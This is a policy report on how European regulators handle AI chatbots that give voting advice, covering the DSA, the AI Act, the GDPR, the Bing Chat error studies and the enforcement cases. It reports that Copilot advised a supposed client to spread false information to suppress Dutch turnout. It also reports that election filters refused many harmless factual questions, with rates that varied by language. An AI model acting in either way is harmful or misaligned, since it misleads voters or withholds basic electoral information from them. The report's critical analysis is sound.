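# Which regulators should oversee AI chatbots that give voting advice in Europe

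## Voting advice from chatbots and the authorities concerned

Voting advice is an answer that recommends or ranks parties or candidates for a particular user. For example, a week before the October 2025 parliamentary election, a Dutch voter might tell ChatGPT that she wants stronger nature protection, a higher wealth tax and fewer flights from Schiphol airport, and ask which party she should vote for. Within seconds, the chatbot might name GroenLinks-PvdA, the joint list of the Greens and Labour, and give a reason for each of her wishes, but leave out the Party for the Animals, which shares all three. No one would have compared the manifestos, although the reply would read as if someone had.

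ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat are general-purpose assistants, which are chatbots built for many tasks and not designed for elections. No European authority is solely responsible for overseeing what they tell voters. Data protection authorities, electoral authorities, platform regulators and the European Commission are each responsible for part of this, mostly under laws written for other purposes. Which of them can act depends on how the chatbot produces an answer and what kind of answer it gives.

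### How the party's name comes about

An assistant runs on a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The software splits the voter's message into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model gives a probability to every token that could follow. The software picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again until the answer is complete. Developers also train the model to give answers that people find helpful, and they usually put standing instructions before the conversation, so the same model may name one party, list three or decline to choose. The program names "GroenLinks-PvdA" because that name is likely to follow a message like hers, and it never has to compare her wishes with a table of party positions.

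In *Fact check*, a Euronews article, Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien quote Joost van der Burgt, a project manager at the Dutch data protection authority, who calls these models "basically statistical machines". He says a model tends towards the party that looks like a safe choice for the user's end of the spectrum and has trouble distinguishing parties that agree on most issues. That would explain the missing Party for the Animals, but it explains less well why the four chatbots his authority tested in October 2025 so often recommended JA21, a young right-wing party with comparatively little press coverage.

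Many assistants can also search the web. The model writes a search query, and the software fetches pages and adds passages from them to the text from which the model predicts its answer. The party it names then depends partly on current documents and partly on associations from training, and voters can seldom tell which. *Zwischen Suchmaschine und Gesprächspartner* (2026), a survey of 2,009 German chatbot users by the Landesanstalt für Medien NRW, the media authority of North Rhine-Westphalia, found that 67% of first questions on a political topic of the user's choice triggered a web search, compared with 47% of follow-up questions. When the researchers supplied the topic through an invented headline, the shares fell to 38% and 24%. The survey covered political questions in general, but a voter who first asks about housing policy and then asks whom to vote for may be less likely to trigger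 a search with the second question.

The quality of a chatbot's answer also depends on the text its search retrieves. Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Polistemics*, gave three current models prepared passages on party positions in the 2025 German and Dutch elections, and scored whether the answers were faithful to the passage, impartial and suitably certain. On the German material, the average score was 97% when the passage stated the position clearly, 85% when it was vague and 80% when two passages contradicted each other. The researchers attribute part of the problem to what a model already associates with a party's name. The models only had to describe a position, which is easier than choosing a party for someone.

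Developers can set which sources a chatbot prefers and which norms it follows, as the economic research institute DIW Berlin points out, but some of them admit that they often cannot fully explain how a given answer arose. Answers also vary from voter to voter. In *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*, Hsu reports on a research project whose leaders thought it too early to draw firm conclusions about bias or accuracy, but already warned voters not to treat AI as a neutral source.

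The makers of a voting advice application do most of their work before voters use it. StemWijzer and Kieskompas in the Netherlands and the Wahl-O-Mat in Germany are questionnaires that match a user's answers to documented party positions. A team of political and educational scientists, statisticians, young voters and other experts draws up the Wahl-O-Mat's statements with civic education centres; there were 38 for the 2025 federal election, according to *A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools* (2025). For each statement, the Wahl-O-Mat records every party's stance (agree, neutral or disagree) and its reasons.

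The voter responds to the same statements as the parties, and a published rule scores how closely their answers match. In the Wahl-O-Mat, a party gets two points for an identical answer, one for an answer one step away, and none for an opposite answer. Statements the voter marks as important count double, and skipped statements are left out. If a voter answers all 38 statements and marks none as important, a party can score at most 76 points. A party whose answers are identical on 20 statements, one step away on 10 and opposite on 8 gets 50 points, a match of about 66%. Anyone can check the calculation, and the same answers always give the same ranking.

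The questionnaire also has weaknesses. Its makers choose the statements, and a different choice would produce different matches. Jianlong Zhu, a computer scientist at Saarland University, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that a user who does not understand 10 of the 38 statements ends up clicking at random, whereas a chatbot can explain the terms. Some developers try to combine the questionnaire and the chatbot. Michel Schimpf's team built wahl.chat for the 2025 German election to answer from party manifestos and to tell users when a manifesto does not address their question, with a separate web search for checking claims. Naomi Kamoen of Tilburg University has helped develop a chatbot that explains the statements in a voting advice application, using answers that researchers wrote beforehand.

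Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, would also prefer tools that draw on a curated and verified database. But he told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that general-purpose tools have to be compared with the alternative, since few voters will spend hours researching their options. He added that these tools are becoming more accurate.

### Facts, descriptions and recommendations

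People ask chatbots for different kinds of help with elections, and these raise different legal questions. Some ask about procedure, such as the polling date, how to register or which identity document to bring. These questions have one correct answer, which an electoral authority or ministry usually publishes. A wrong answer can cause someone to lose their vote. McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that it did not take long to find wrong answers during the 2026 American campaign. For a regulator, the issues are accuracy, who must correct errors and how fast.

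Others ask where a party stands on rent control or defence. The answer can be checked against a manifesto, though less conclusively, because the assistant chooses what to include and can slant a summary without saying anything false. The evidence on chatbots that only provide information is fairly reassuring. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025), UK residents researched climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy with either a chatbot or a search engine. Both groups came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, to almost the same degree, and the chatbot users needed 6 to 10% less time. However, the participants were researching issues and did not ask a chatbot to pick a party.

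A personal recommendation cannot be checked against a manifesto. The user must first disclose political views, and the reply bears directly on the vote. The New Republic mentions a woman in Los Angeles County who photographed her ballot and asked the assistant Claude whom to vote for. Van der Burgt wants chatbots to refuse such requests, as they already do when someone asks how to make an improvised weapon. Zhu similarly says users should ask chatbots about parties but not for recommendations.

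The line between recommending a party and describing one is hard to maintain. If an assistant refuses to recommend a party, a voter can ask which parties support each of the three policies she wants, and then which party came up most often. The assistant would only have described parties, but she would have her recommendation. A rule limited to explicit recommendations would miss this case, but extending it to every description of a party would also cover a lot of useful information.

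### How many people ask

In surveys, between 3% and 13% of people say they turn to chatbots for help with their vote, and much of the spread comes from the wording of the question. The highest and most quoted figure, 13%, comes from Luettgau and colleagues, who surveyed 2,499 eligible UK voters in the four days after the general election of July 2024. Among the 1,024 chatbot users, 32% had used one for current affairs or political issues in the run-up, or 13% of the whole sample. Current affairs is a wider category than voting, though, and only 9% of respondents named chatbots when asked where they had got political information over the previous four weeks.

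For the Netherlands the figures concern intentions. In the survey behind AlgoSoc's *1 in 10 Dutch citizens are likely to ask AI* (2025), a university consortium asked 1,220 people before the October election how likely they were to consult a chatbot for advice on candidates, parties or election issues. One in ten called it likely, 13% said maybe and 77% unlikely. Age made a large difference:

| Age group | Likely | Maybe | Unlikely |
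|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 17.2% | 18.6% | 64.2% |
| 35–54 | 8.4% | 15.9% | 75.7% |
| 55 and over | 5.9% | 9.9% | 84.2% |

de León, Votta and colleagues, who wrote up the results, extrapolate to 1.8 million citizens. That is a tenth of the whole Dutch population, children included; a tenth of the electorate would be nearer 1.3 million.

The survey question closest to voting advice in the strict sense comes from Scotland. *From chatbots to the ballotbox* (Luxton, Frelin and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the week before the Scottish Parliament election of May 2026, 7% of respondents, and 13% of those aged 16 to 24, said they had used a chatbot to help them decide whom to vote for. American use looks lower. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that 8% of adults in October 2026 used chatbots for election information of any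 kind. According to the local news report *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), 76% of that group looked for candidates' positions, 40% for facts about registering and voting, and 40%, or about 3% of all adults, for suggestions on how to choose whom to vote for.

These are minorities, but even small minorities can matter under proportional representation. A party needs about 0.67% of the vote for each of the 150 seats in the Dutch lower house. If a tenth of voters asked a chatbot and a tenth of those switched to the same party on its advice, that party would gain at least one seat. Whether people do follow the advice is far less certain. In the UK survey, 60% of those who had used chatbots for politics felt no influence on their voting intentions, though people sometimes misjudge what influenced them.

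### The five bodies of law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers the handling of information about identifiable people. It puts political opinions, including those a voter shares with a chatbot, in a special category that companies may process only under narrow exceptions, such as explicit consent. Each member state has an independent data protection authority to enforce the regulation.

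The Digital Services Act regulates online intermediaries, including platforms and search engines. Once the Commission designates a service with at least 45 million monthly EU users as very large, the provider must assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms the service could cause, including harms to elections. The Commission enforces these duties, including for ChatGPT, which it designated as a very large search engine in August 2026. A Digital Services Coordinator in each country, such as the ACM in the Netherlands, coordinates enforcement for smaller services.

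The AI Act treats AI systems separately from the models they are built on. National market surveillance authorities enforce the rules on systems, including the high-risk category for systems meant to influence votes. The duties for that category apply only from December 2027. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models and some of the systems built on them. Peters and colleagues write that the Digital Services Act and the AI Act both mandate assessment of AI applications that influence elections. However, the Digital Services Act requires it only for designated services, and the AI Act only for systems whose provider specifies influencing votes as their intended purpose.

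The political advertising regulation, which has applied in full since October 2025, requires labels on political advertisements and restricts using personal data to target them. It covers messages from or on behalf of political actors, and other messages designed to influence a vote, normally when someone pays for them. Voting advice that a chatbot gives without payment does not fit this description well.

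The powers of electoral authorities such as the Dutch Kiesraad or the Irish Electoral Commission depend on national electoral law and do not necessarily cover voting aids. A Dutch ministerial briefing (copy on berthub.eu) treats voting aids, including those generated by AI, as part of the public debate around elections, in which the government has no role.

| Law | Who enforces it | What triggers it | Maximum sanction |
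|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Data protection authorities | Processing personal data; stricter conditions for political opinions | €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
| Digital Services Act | The Commission for the strictest duties of very large services; Digital Services Coordinators and other national authorities for smaller services | Offering an intermediary service in the EU; designation triggers the strictest duties | 6% of worldwide annual turnover |
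| AI Act | Market surveillance authorities for AI systems; the AI Office for general-purpose AI models and some systems | Placing a system or model on the EU market, or using a system; intended purpose largely decides whether a system is high-risk | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for prohibited practices; €15 million or 3% for breaches of the high-risk or model rules; for most companies the higher figure applies |
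| Political advertising regulation | Data protection authorities for targeting; Digital Services Coordinators and other national authorities for transparency | Preparing, placing, promoting, publishing or spreading a political advertisement | 6% of annual income, budget or worldwide turnover; the GDPR maximum for targeting breaches |
| National electoral law | Electoral authorities, ministries, prosecutors and courts, depending on the country | Differs by country | No common EU maximum |

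## Bing Chat in 2023 and 2024, and the EU's election guidelines

Microsoft added Bing Chat to its Bing search engine in February 2023. The assistant ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 model, searched the web through Bing's index and added links to its answers. The free version of ChatGPT could not search the web at the time, so Bing Chat was one of the few assistants that could answer questions about a current election. It was also the first whose election answers led a European regulator to act, because it was part of a search engine that EU law already covered.

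### The test on three elections

The evidence came from two non-profit organisations, AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics. For *Generative AI and elections* (2023), they questioned Bing Chat before the Bavarian and Hessian state elections of 8 October 2023 and the Swiss federal election of 22 October. Political scientists, computer scientists and journalists helped write the questions. Most were about procedure, polls, candidates and party positions, but some asked for voting advice, such as whom to vote for in the canton of Schaffhausen to lower health insurance premiums. From 21 August to 2 October, software opened a new browser for each question, connected through a Swiss or German internet address and left Bing Chat on its default setting.

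The researchers had written 3,515 questions but could use only 867, because Microsoft's barriers against automated access kept interrupting the collection. They asked these 867 repeatedly and gathered 5,759 answers. Thirteen people then coded 1,374 of the answers as accurate, evasive or containing a factual error.

| Language of the question | Answers coded | Accurate | Evasive | With factual errors |
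|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 259 | 52% | 28% | 20% |
| German | 792 | 28% | 35% | 37% |
| French | 323 | 19% | 58% | 24% |
| All | 1,374 | 30% | 39% | 31% |

Many errors were about basic facts. Bing Chat repeatedly named Volker Bouffier as the conservatives' lead candidate in Hesse, more than a year after he had left politics. It got the list of Hessian candidates right on 24 August and wrong again a week later, and over thirteen attempts it was right about one time in five. On 12 September it put the Bavarian party Freie Wähler at 4% in the polls, when forecasts that day gave the party 12 to 17%, according to AlgorithmWatch's *New research*. It also invented scandals, in one answer falsely accusing a Swiss member of parliament of taking money from a pharmaceutical lobby group. It often linked to respectable news sites alongside false figures, although those sites had reported the correct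 ones.

The overall error rate of 31% depends heavily on the choice of questions. The researchers repeated some of them dozens of times, and nobody knows how often real voters asked the same things. The language gap is also hard to interpret, because the French questions were all about Switzerland, where Bing Chat did worse in general. Only 17% of its answers about the Swiss election were accurate, compared with 42% for Bavaria and 51% for Hesse. The "evasive" category included refusals to say who was standing for parliament, which left voters without basic information, as well as refusals to pick a party, which were arguably right. Even a correct answer counted as evasive if it came with a warning that the information might be incomplete.

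The study gives no separate figure for voting advice, but its examples show how weak the safeguard was. Bing Chat declined to name anyone for the voter in Schaffhausen, saying it had to stay politically neutral, and offered search results instead. Yet when the researchers asked which Swiss politicians were especially committed to freedom, it listed five, four of them from the right-wing Swiss People's Party. A voter who cares about freedom could easily take this list as a recommendation.

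Microsoft learned of the first results shortly before the German elections. It replied that it had already made Bing Chat more accurate and had corrected some of the answers. It also advised people to use a stricter setting for sensitive topics, but did not make that setting the default. When the researchers retested Bing Chat by hand in November, it gave correct poll figures and no longer recommended extremist channels on the messaging service Telegram, as it had in September. But it still made up a corruption story in two of three attempts, and its sources included AlgorithmWatch's own press release about Bing Chat's errors. The retest was too small to give a new error rate, but it suggests that Microsoft had corrected particular answers without removing the cause of the errors.

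### What the Digital Services Act required of Bing

The European Commission had designated Bing and Google Search as very large online search engines on 25 April 2023, according to its press release *Digital Services Act* (2023). The strictest duties applied from the end of August, about six weeks before the votes in Bavaria and Hesse.

Articles 34 and 35 matter most for elections. Article 34 requires the provider to identify and assess systemic risks from the design, functioning or use of the service and its related systems, including "any actual or foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes". The provider must repeat the assessment every year and before launching a feature likely to have a critical effect on these risks. Article 35 requires it to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks it has found, such as changing the design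 of the service or testing its algorithms.

Neither article makes a wrong answer illegal. In one test answer, Bing Chat wrongly said that Hesse would vote on 28 January 2023. To act on this, the Commission would have to ask whether Microsoft had considered that its assistant might give wrong election dates, how many voters that could affect, and whether its countermeasures were adequate. A single mistake proves little about any of this, so a study with over a thousand coded answers was useful to a regulator because it could show a high error rate that persisted after the company had heard about it.

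Some of the evidence had no bearing on EU law, however, because 744 of the 1,374 coded answers (54%) were about the election in Switzerland, which is not a member state. Outsiders also had little chance of checking what Microsoft had done. Bing's first transparency report, from November 2023, mentioned Bing Chat once and did not explain how Microsoft dealt with the risks to elections. The risk assessment is a separate document, which providers do not have to publish until after an independent audit.

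An assistant's legal duties also depended on which service it was part of. Bing Chat came under Articles 34 and 35 as a feature of Bing, while ChatGPT, which offered the same GPT-4 model to paying users, had no comparable duties until its designation in August 2026. Google's Gemini fell between these two cases. It had its own web address, but *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues, 2025) argues that it could count as a system related to Google's search engine, and notes that the Commission included Google when it asked companies about generative AI and elections.

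### The guidelines of March 2024

Article 35 does not specify what counts as an adequate measure against a chatbot's errors. The Commission tried to fill this gap before the European Parliament elections of 6 to 9 June 2024 by publishing election guidelines on 26 March, which it formally adopted a month later. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (2024) cover much more than chatbots, including political advertising, recommender systems and influencers. The section on generative AI distinguishes between people who use AI to deceive voters and AI systems that produce false information by themselves. Much of it concerns fake images and recordings, but several recommendations apply directly to a chatbot's answers.

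Providers should try to base election information on reliable sources, such as the electoral authorities, and make sure that references match the cited page, which Bing Chat had often failed to do. Where possible, answers should show their sources. Providers should also warn users about possible errors and suggest that they check with an authoritative source. An assistant that followed this advice would have been marked "evasive" more often in the 2023 study.

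The Commission recommends that before releasing a system, a provider should have its own staff and outside experts try to provoke harmful election answers, document the results and then release the system in stages. After release, the provider should measure the accuracy of answers to election questions, among other things, and keep monitoring them. The Commission sets no minimum accuracy and lets the provider choose the measure. It adds that all these recommendations apply only as far as they are technically feasible.

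Two of the Commission's more general recommendations also matter for chatbots. Safeguards should work in the local language and electoral context, and they should be in place at least one to six months before an election and for at least a month afterwards. For regional elections, such as those in Bavaria and Hesse, providers need to apply them only if their own risk assessment shows a possible effect.

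The guidelines do not specifically address voting advice. An assistant could recommend a party to a voter and still satisfy every recommendation on answers if it cited the manifesto correctly, linked to the electoral authority and warned that it might be wrong. The Commission comes closest to addressing voting advice when it refers to services that can create "deceptive, biased, false or misleading" content. An assistant that favours one party could count as biased, but the guidelines do not explain how to establish bias.

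The guidelines also have limited legal force. Article 35 is binding, but the guidelines describe what the Commission regards as good practice under it. A provider may choose other measures, but must then prove to the Commission that they are equally effective, according to the press release quoted in *Guidelines for providers of VLOPs and VLOSEs* (Lacourt, 2024). Having to justify departures from the list puts some pressure on companies, but equal effectiveness is hard to judge when nobody has set the level of accuracy the measures should achieve. The Commission also cannot fine a company for ignoring the guidelines; it would have to show a breach of Article 35 itself. For services without a designation, which in 2024 included ChatGPT, the guidelines were only a possible "source of inspiration".

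### The requests to Microsoft

On 14 March 2024, before it published the guidelines, the Commission sent requests for information to Bing, Google Search, Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok, YouTube and X. They had until 5 April to answer the questions about elections and until 26 April to answer the rest, according to Pinsent Masons' *Gen-AI risk management under Digital Services Act scrutiny*. Voting advice was not the main concern; the Associated Press' *Europe asks Google, Facebook, TikTok and other platforms* (2024) gives the viral spread of deepfakes as its example of a risk.

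Microsoft replied, but the Commission found that internal documents and data were missing. On 17 May it issued a formal decision under Article 67(3) demanding them by 27 May, ten days before the European elections began. The European Commission's *Commission compels Microsoft to provide information under the Digital Services Act* (2024) says Bing may have breached the law by failing to deal properly with the risks of generative AI, including false answers, deepfakes and automated manipulation that could mislead voters. The demand concerned Bing's image generator and its assistant, which Microsoft had by then renamed Copilot.

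The penalties depended on the form of the request. The Commission can fine a company for giving an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer to an ordinary request, but not for failing to answer. Once it has issued a decision, it can also fine the company for not replying in time. The limit is 1% of annual income or worldwide turnover, which for Microsoft would have been more than $2 billion, and the Commission can add periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover. To punish Microsoft for misleading voters rather than for withholding information, the Commission would first have had to open formal proceedings and establish a breach of Article 34 or 35.

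Stanusch and colleagues report that, by the autumn of 2025, Microsoft's answers were not public and the Commission had announced no formal investigation. As far as the public could see, the first case ended without a finding on whether Bing Chat's errors had broken the law. The Commission may have been satisfied with the documents or decided that the case was too weak. It has never had to say which, because a request for information does not commit it to any further step.

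The Commission's pressure may still have had some effect, since both Microsoft and Google made their assistants more cautious that spring, but journalists probably deserve at least part of the credit. In March and April, AI Forensics and the Dutch television programme Nieuwsuur asked Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT to write campaign strategies for the European elections. Copilot advised one supposed client, who wanted to keep Dutch voters at home, to spread false information through anonymous channels. Nieuwsuur told the companies what it had found. By 25 April, three weeks before the Commission's decision, Gemini was refusing all ten test questions in English and Dutch. Microsoft introduced a similar filter in May.

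### Refusals in ten languages

The new filters worked separately from the language models. A program assessed the user's message and the model's reply and, if it classified the conversation as too risky, replaced the answer with a standard sentence. On Copilot, users saw a standard sentence saying that the assistant could not respond to the topic and referring them to Bing's search results.

In July 2024, *Chatbots*, by Romano, Stanusch and colleagues, measured how often this happened. The researchers wrote 50 questions about the European elections, which had just taken place, and 50 about the American presidential election in November. Some were factual, such as whether voting in European elections is compulsory. Others asked for voting advice, such as which American candidate to choose if one cares about climate change. The researchers translated the questions from English into nine languages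 and put each of the 1,000 versions to Copilot twice from Dutch internet addresses. They tested Gemini and ChatGPT by hand, with 100 questions in five languages.

Copilot refused about half of the questions, 50% for the European elections and 54% for the American one. The averages conceal very large differences between languages:

| Language | Refusals, European elections | Refusals, American election |
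|---|---|---|
| English | 90% | 96% |
| Polish | 80% | 68% |
| French | 72% | 74% |
| German | 28% | 20% |
| Romanian | 20–30% | 64% |
| Greek | 20–30% | 20% |

German has more native speakers in the EU than any other language, so the size of a language does not explain the pattern. Refusals also varied with wording. When the researchers changed only the name of the election in a question, Copilot refused 81% of versions with "European parliamentary" and 62% of those with "Euro". This suggests that the filter reacted more to particular phrases than to the risk of a misleading answer.

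Gemini refused 98 of its 100 questions. The two exceptions were requests in German for the latest election news, which it answered with lists from YouTube Music that included a pop song by Dua Lipa. ChatGPT had no election filter and answered most questions in detail. In one answer, it wrongly said that no EU country makes voting in European elections compulsory. Belgium, for example, does.

The filter also depended on how people reached the model. Developers who build products on Gemini or OpenAI's models connect to them directly through an API instead of the public website. The researchers sent the ten campaign questions from the spring to eleven models through APIs, and none had the election filter. Google had protected its own website but not the products other companies built on Gemini. Articles 34 and 35 do little about this, because a small company with a chatbot based on Gemini is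 not a very large search engine.

The refusal rate alone does not measure how well a chatbot served voters, because the researchers did not systematically check whether the remaining answers were correct. A Greek voter who received an answer may have been better served than an English speaker who received none. Copilot refused nine in ten English questions about the European elections. Some of these must have been harmless, since the list included several questions on matters such as who may stand as a candidate.

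This unevenness across languages is a problem for regulators. Belgians all vote for the European Parliament on the same day, but if Copilot behaved in Belgium as it did in the test, it would have refused to answer French-speaking voters more than twice as often as Dutch-speaking ones. Under the guidelines, safeguards should work in the local language, and a filter that works mainly in English does not meet that standard. Such a filter can also mislead regulators. An official in Brussels who tried Copilot in English would have concluded that Microsoft had blocked nearly all election questions, when most questions in Dutch and German still got through.

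It is less clear what regulators should ask for instead. Romano and colleagues want assistants to refuse sensitive election questions consistently across languages, and want companies to document their filters and let researchers test them. They say the Commission has explicitly recommended such refusals, but that overstates the guidelines, which call for filters against prompts that break a provider's own terms of service. For ordinary questions about an election, the guidelines favour accurate answers from official sources. Democracy Reporting International's *Inconsistent and Unreliable*, a later audit of chatbot answers about German elections, recommends that chatbots give no information about the electoral process. That would stop them from giving wrong polling dates, but it would also withhold the kind of answer that is easiest to get right.

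Consistency across languages is also not enough on its own. Three months after the first test, the researchers asked Copilot the 50 European questions again in four languages. Refusals had fallen from 90% to 30% in English and from 80% to 28% in Polish, and the rate was roughly 30% in all four languages. Copilot treated the languages almost equally because it had stopped refusing most questions. Microsoft had not announced the change, and the researchers noticed it only by chance. The change may not have conflicted with the guidelines, since the recommended month after the European elections was over, but by October an authority relying on the July figures would have had outdated refusal rates.

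These results are now dated, because the companies have since replaced the models behind all three assistants. Microsoft had also renamed Bing Chat by the end of 2023. ChatGPT gained web search in late 2024, and AI Forensics' *Searching for Moderation* found that it still handled election questions much less consistently than Copilot and Gemini. The gap in German, at least, seems to have narrowed. After tests on the state elections of autumn 2024, AlgorithmWatch reported that its work had made Copilot's German safeguards substantially more reliable. In Democracy Reporting International's audit, Copilot and Gemini declined questions about the electoral process in both German and English, while Grok and one version of ChatGPT answered them, each giving two false or misleading responses out of 30. Microsoft's *EU Digital Services Act information* reports about 155 million monthly EU users for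 Bing in the second half of 2025. This is far above the threshold for a very large search engine, so Articles 34 and 35 still apply to any assistant that Microsoft builds into Bing.

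## How platform regulators supervised elections from 2024 to 2026

The Commission's formal demand to Microsoft was unusual. Around most elections, the authorities that enforce the Digital Services Act send letters and questionnaires, meet the companies and collect reports from the public. This routine suits social media, where regulators worry about posts, videos and advertisements that reach many people at once. Between 2024 and 2026 it hardly covered the answers of general-purpose assistants, although some of the companies involved offered such assistants.

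### Who may act against which service

An authority's powers depend on the size of the service and on the country where its provider is based. Authorities in the country whose citizens are voting often have the least power.

| Authority | Very large services | Other services |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Alone enforces the duties on systemic risks, including risks to elections; can also enforce the other duties | No direct enforcement |
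| Coordinator in the provider's home country | Can enforce the other duties unless the Commission has opened a case | Enforces the Act |
| Coordinator in the country that votes | Receives complaints, organises meetings, passes evidence to the Commission | Receives complaints and forwards them, unless the provider is based there |

Rita Wezenbeek, one of the European Commission's two directors for online platforms, told the Dutch Senate in September 2025 that Ireland is the home country for most large platforms in the Netherlands. The two directorates had about 200 staff for some 25 very large platforms, according to the transcript, the Eerste Kamer's *Verslag van een deskundigenbijeenkomst* (2025). Wezenbeek stressed that the Commission does not interfere in national electoral rules.

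The ACM, the Dutch Digital Services Coordinator, has had full powers since 4 February 2025. It received 727 complaints that year, up from 256 in 2024, according to its *Digital Services Act Jaarverslag 2025*. It forwarded 316 of them to coordinators in other countries and used the rest for its own investigations and priorities. A national authority's investigation can still lead to a larger case. For example, the ACM's investigation into the sale of vapes to minors on Snapchat is now part of a wider investigation with the Commission. The ACM reports no such investigation into elections or chatbots.

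If a Dutch voter had complained in October 2025 that ChatGPT had left a suitable party out of its advice, the ACM would probably have forwarded the complaint to Ireland, because OpenAI serves European users through a company in Dublin. The Irish regulator could have done little, because ChatGPT did not yet have the duties of a very large service. The Act's general rules cover matters such as clear terms of service and the handling of reports about illegal content, and recommending an unsuitable party is not illegal. If the voter had complained about Copilot in Bing instead, the Commission would have had jurisdiction.

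None of these authorities decides which political statements are true. An ACM official, Koppenol, told the senators that her organisation does not decide what counts as disinformation and looks only at how platforms set up their systems. This protects free debate, but it means the ACM would not rule on whether a chatbot had described a party correctly.

### Roundtables, stress tests and the toolkit

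At a roundtable, platforms meet the national coordinator, the electoral authority, ministries and often the Commission. The participants agree on who informs whom if something goes wrong, when to involve more senior people, and what national law prohibits. Wezenbeek said seven or eight member states had held one, and she believed the Netherlands had been the first.

In February 2025 the Commission published an elections toolkit for the coordinators, which condenses its 2024 election guidelines into steps they can follow. According to Wezenbeek, both documents cover the risk of AI-generated messages, and the remedies include labelling such content and showing which sources the AI used. Showing sources would help voters check a chatbot's answers, but she presented it as a step platforms could take for content that circulates on their services.

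Platforms can also use a rapid response system under a voluntary code of conduct on disinformation, which most large platforms have signed, but X has not. If one company discovers a coordinated campaign, it alerts the others and the coordinator, and each company checks its own service. This works for a video that people copy from TikTok to Facebook, but a chatbot's wrong answer doesn't spread between platforms that way. Another assistant may still make the same mistake if it relies on the same source.

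A stress test is a rehearsal in which companies and authorities work through invented incidents. The Commission held one in April 2024, before the European Parliament elections. Germany's coordinator, the Bundesnetzagentur, followed its example before the federal election of 23 February 2025, with a roundtable on 24 January and a stress test a week later. The publicly named participants were Google, Meta, Microsoft, Snap, TikTok and X; OpenAI was not among them. Google and Microsoft had their own assistants but took part as owners of YouTube, LinkedIn and search engines. The exercise may have improved contacts between the companies and the German authorities, but it did not measure how any assistant answered German voters.

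### Romania and the case against TikTok

The Commission's strongest intervention concerned social media. On 24 November 2024, Călin Georgescu, a little-known far-right candidate, unexpectedly won the first round of Romania's presidential election after videos about him spread widely on TikTok. Romania's president then released intelligence reports on the campaign. Wezenbeek told the Dutch senators that, according to these reports, more than 100 influencers had received money to promote Georgescu, although TikTok said it did not allow political advertising.

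On 5 December 2024 the Commission ordered TikTok to keep all data on possible risks to elections. The Brussels Times' *EU investigates TikTok following suspicions of interference in Romanian elections* reports that the order covered national elections in the EU between 24 November 2024 and 31 March 2025. That period included the German vote. On 6 December, Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of the presidential election. The Commission did not open formal proceedings against TikTok until 17 December. It has no power to annul or postpone an election, and the court did not need its findings.

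The proceedings concern TikTok's recommender systems, especially their manipulation by coordinated or automated accounts, and its policies on political advertising. SCL's *European Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on election risks* also lists whether TikTok dealt diligently with the regional and linguistic aspects of national elections. If the suspicions prove correct, TikTok has breached Articles 34 and 35. No AI assistant is part of the case, but the question about language could apply to one. It would have applied to Copilot, whose election filter refused far more questions in English than in Greek in July 2024.

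The Commission started with unusually good evidence. It had the intelligence reports, TikTok's risk assessments from 2023 and 2024, TikTok's replies to earlier requests and its internal documents, according to The Diplomat's *European Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on Romanian election risks* (2024). The Commission promised to investigate "as a matter of priority".

Proving a breach is still difficult. DSA Observatory's *TikTok and the Romanian elections* discusses an experiment in which the campaign group Global Witness found that TikTok's feed strongly favoured Georgescu over his rival Elena Lasconi. It remained unclear how much of the difference came from manipulation and how much from what users liked to watch. TikTok had also taken some measures against covert networks. The Commission therefore has to establish what a diligent company would have done.

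The investigation had some effect before it reached any conclusion. For the new election in May 2025, TikTok hired more Romanian-speaking moderators, improved its detection and labelling of political accounts and brought in election experts. Wezenbeek declined to say whether this was enough. There is reason to doubt it, because Global Witness tested the platform again before the rerun and found that it disproportionately showed far-right content even to users whose initial interests were politically balanced. Two Romanian members of the European Parliament, Barna and Vasile-Voiculescu (2025), cite this finding in *Inquiry on DSA enforcement*.

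In January 2026 the Commission was still collecting facts. In February its spokesman Thomas Regnier called TikTok "extremely cooperative" (Reuters, *TikTok extremely cooperative with EU's probe on Romania election, Commission spokesperson says*, 2026). In October, almost two years after the first round, he said the Commission was still asking the company for a considerable amount of information and evidence, and that other European elections could supply more (DailyBusiness.ro, *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România*, 2026). The Commission has not yet found a breach or imposed a fine in this case. The preliminary findings it announced against TikTok on 6 November 2026 belong to a separate case and concern the "rabbit hole" effect, in which the platform keeps recommending similar videos (Newsring, *TikTok riscă amendă de 6% din cifra de afaceri pentru practici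 periculoase*, 2026).

Evidence for a similar case about a chatbot would be easier to collect in one respect, because anyone can put the same hundred questions to an assistant and record the answers, while only TikTok can see which accounts worked together. It would be harder to show how many voters received such answers, since the conversations are private and only the company has the logs. The Commission would need the powers it used against TikTok, including the power to order the company to keep data, and would have to use them before the company deleted old conversations or replaced the model.

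### The ACM's two elections

The Dutch parliamentary election of 29 October 2025 was the first national vote for which the ACM had full powers. On 21 July it wrote to 12 large platforms, including Facebook, Snapchat, TikTok and X, to remind them of their obligations. On 6 August it sent them a questionnaire about their measures. In its announcement, the ACM gave illegal hate speech, foreign interference and disinformation as examples of what the platforms should combat. All 12 platforms answered the questionnaire, according to the interior minister's letter to parliament, *Contact platformen in aanloop naar TK25 verkiezing* (Ministerie van BZK, 2025).

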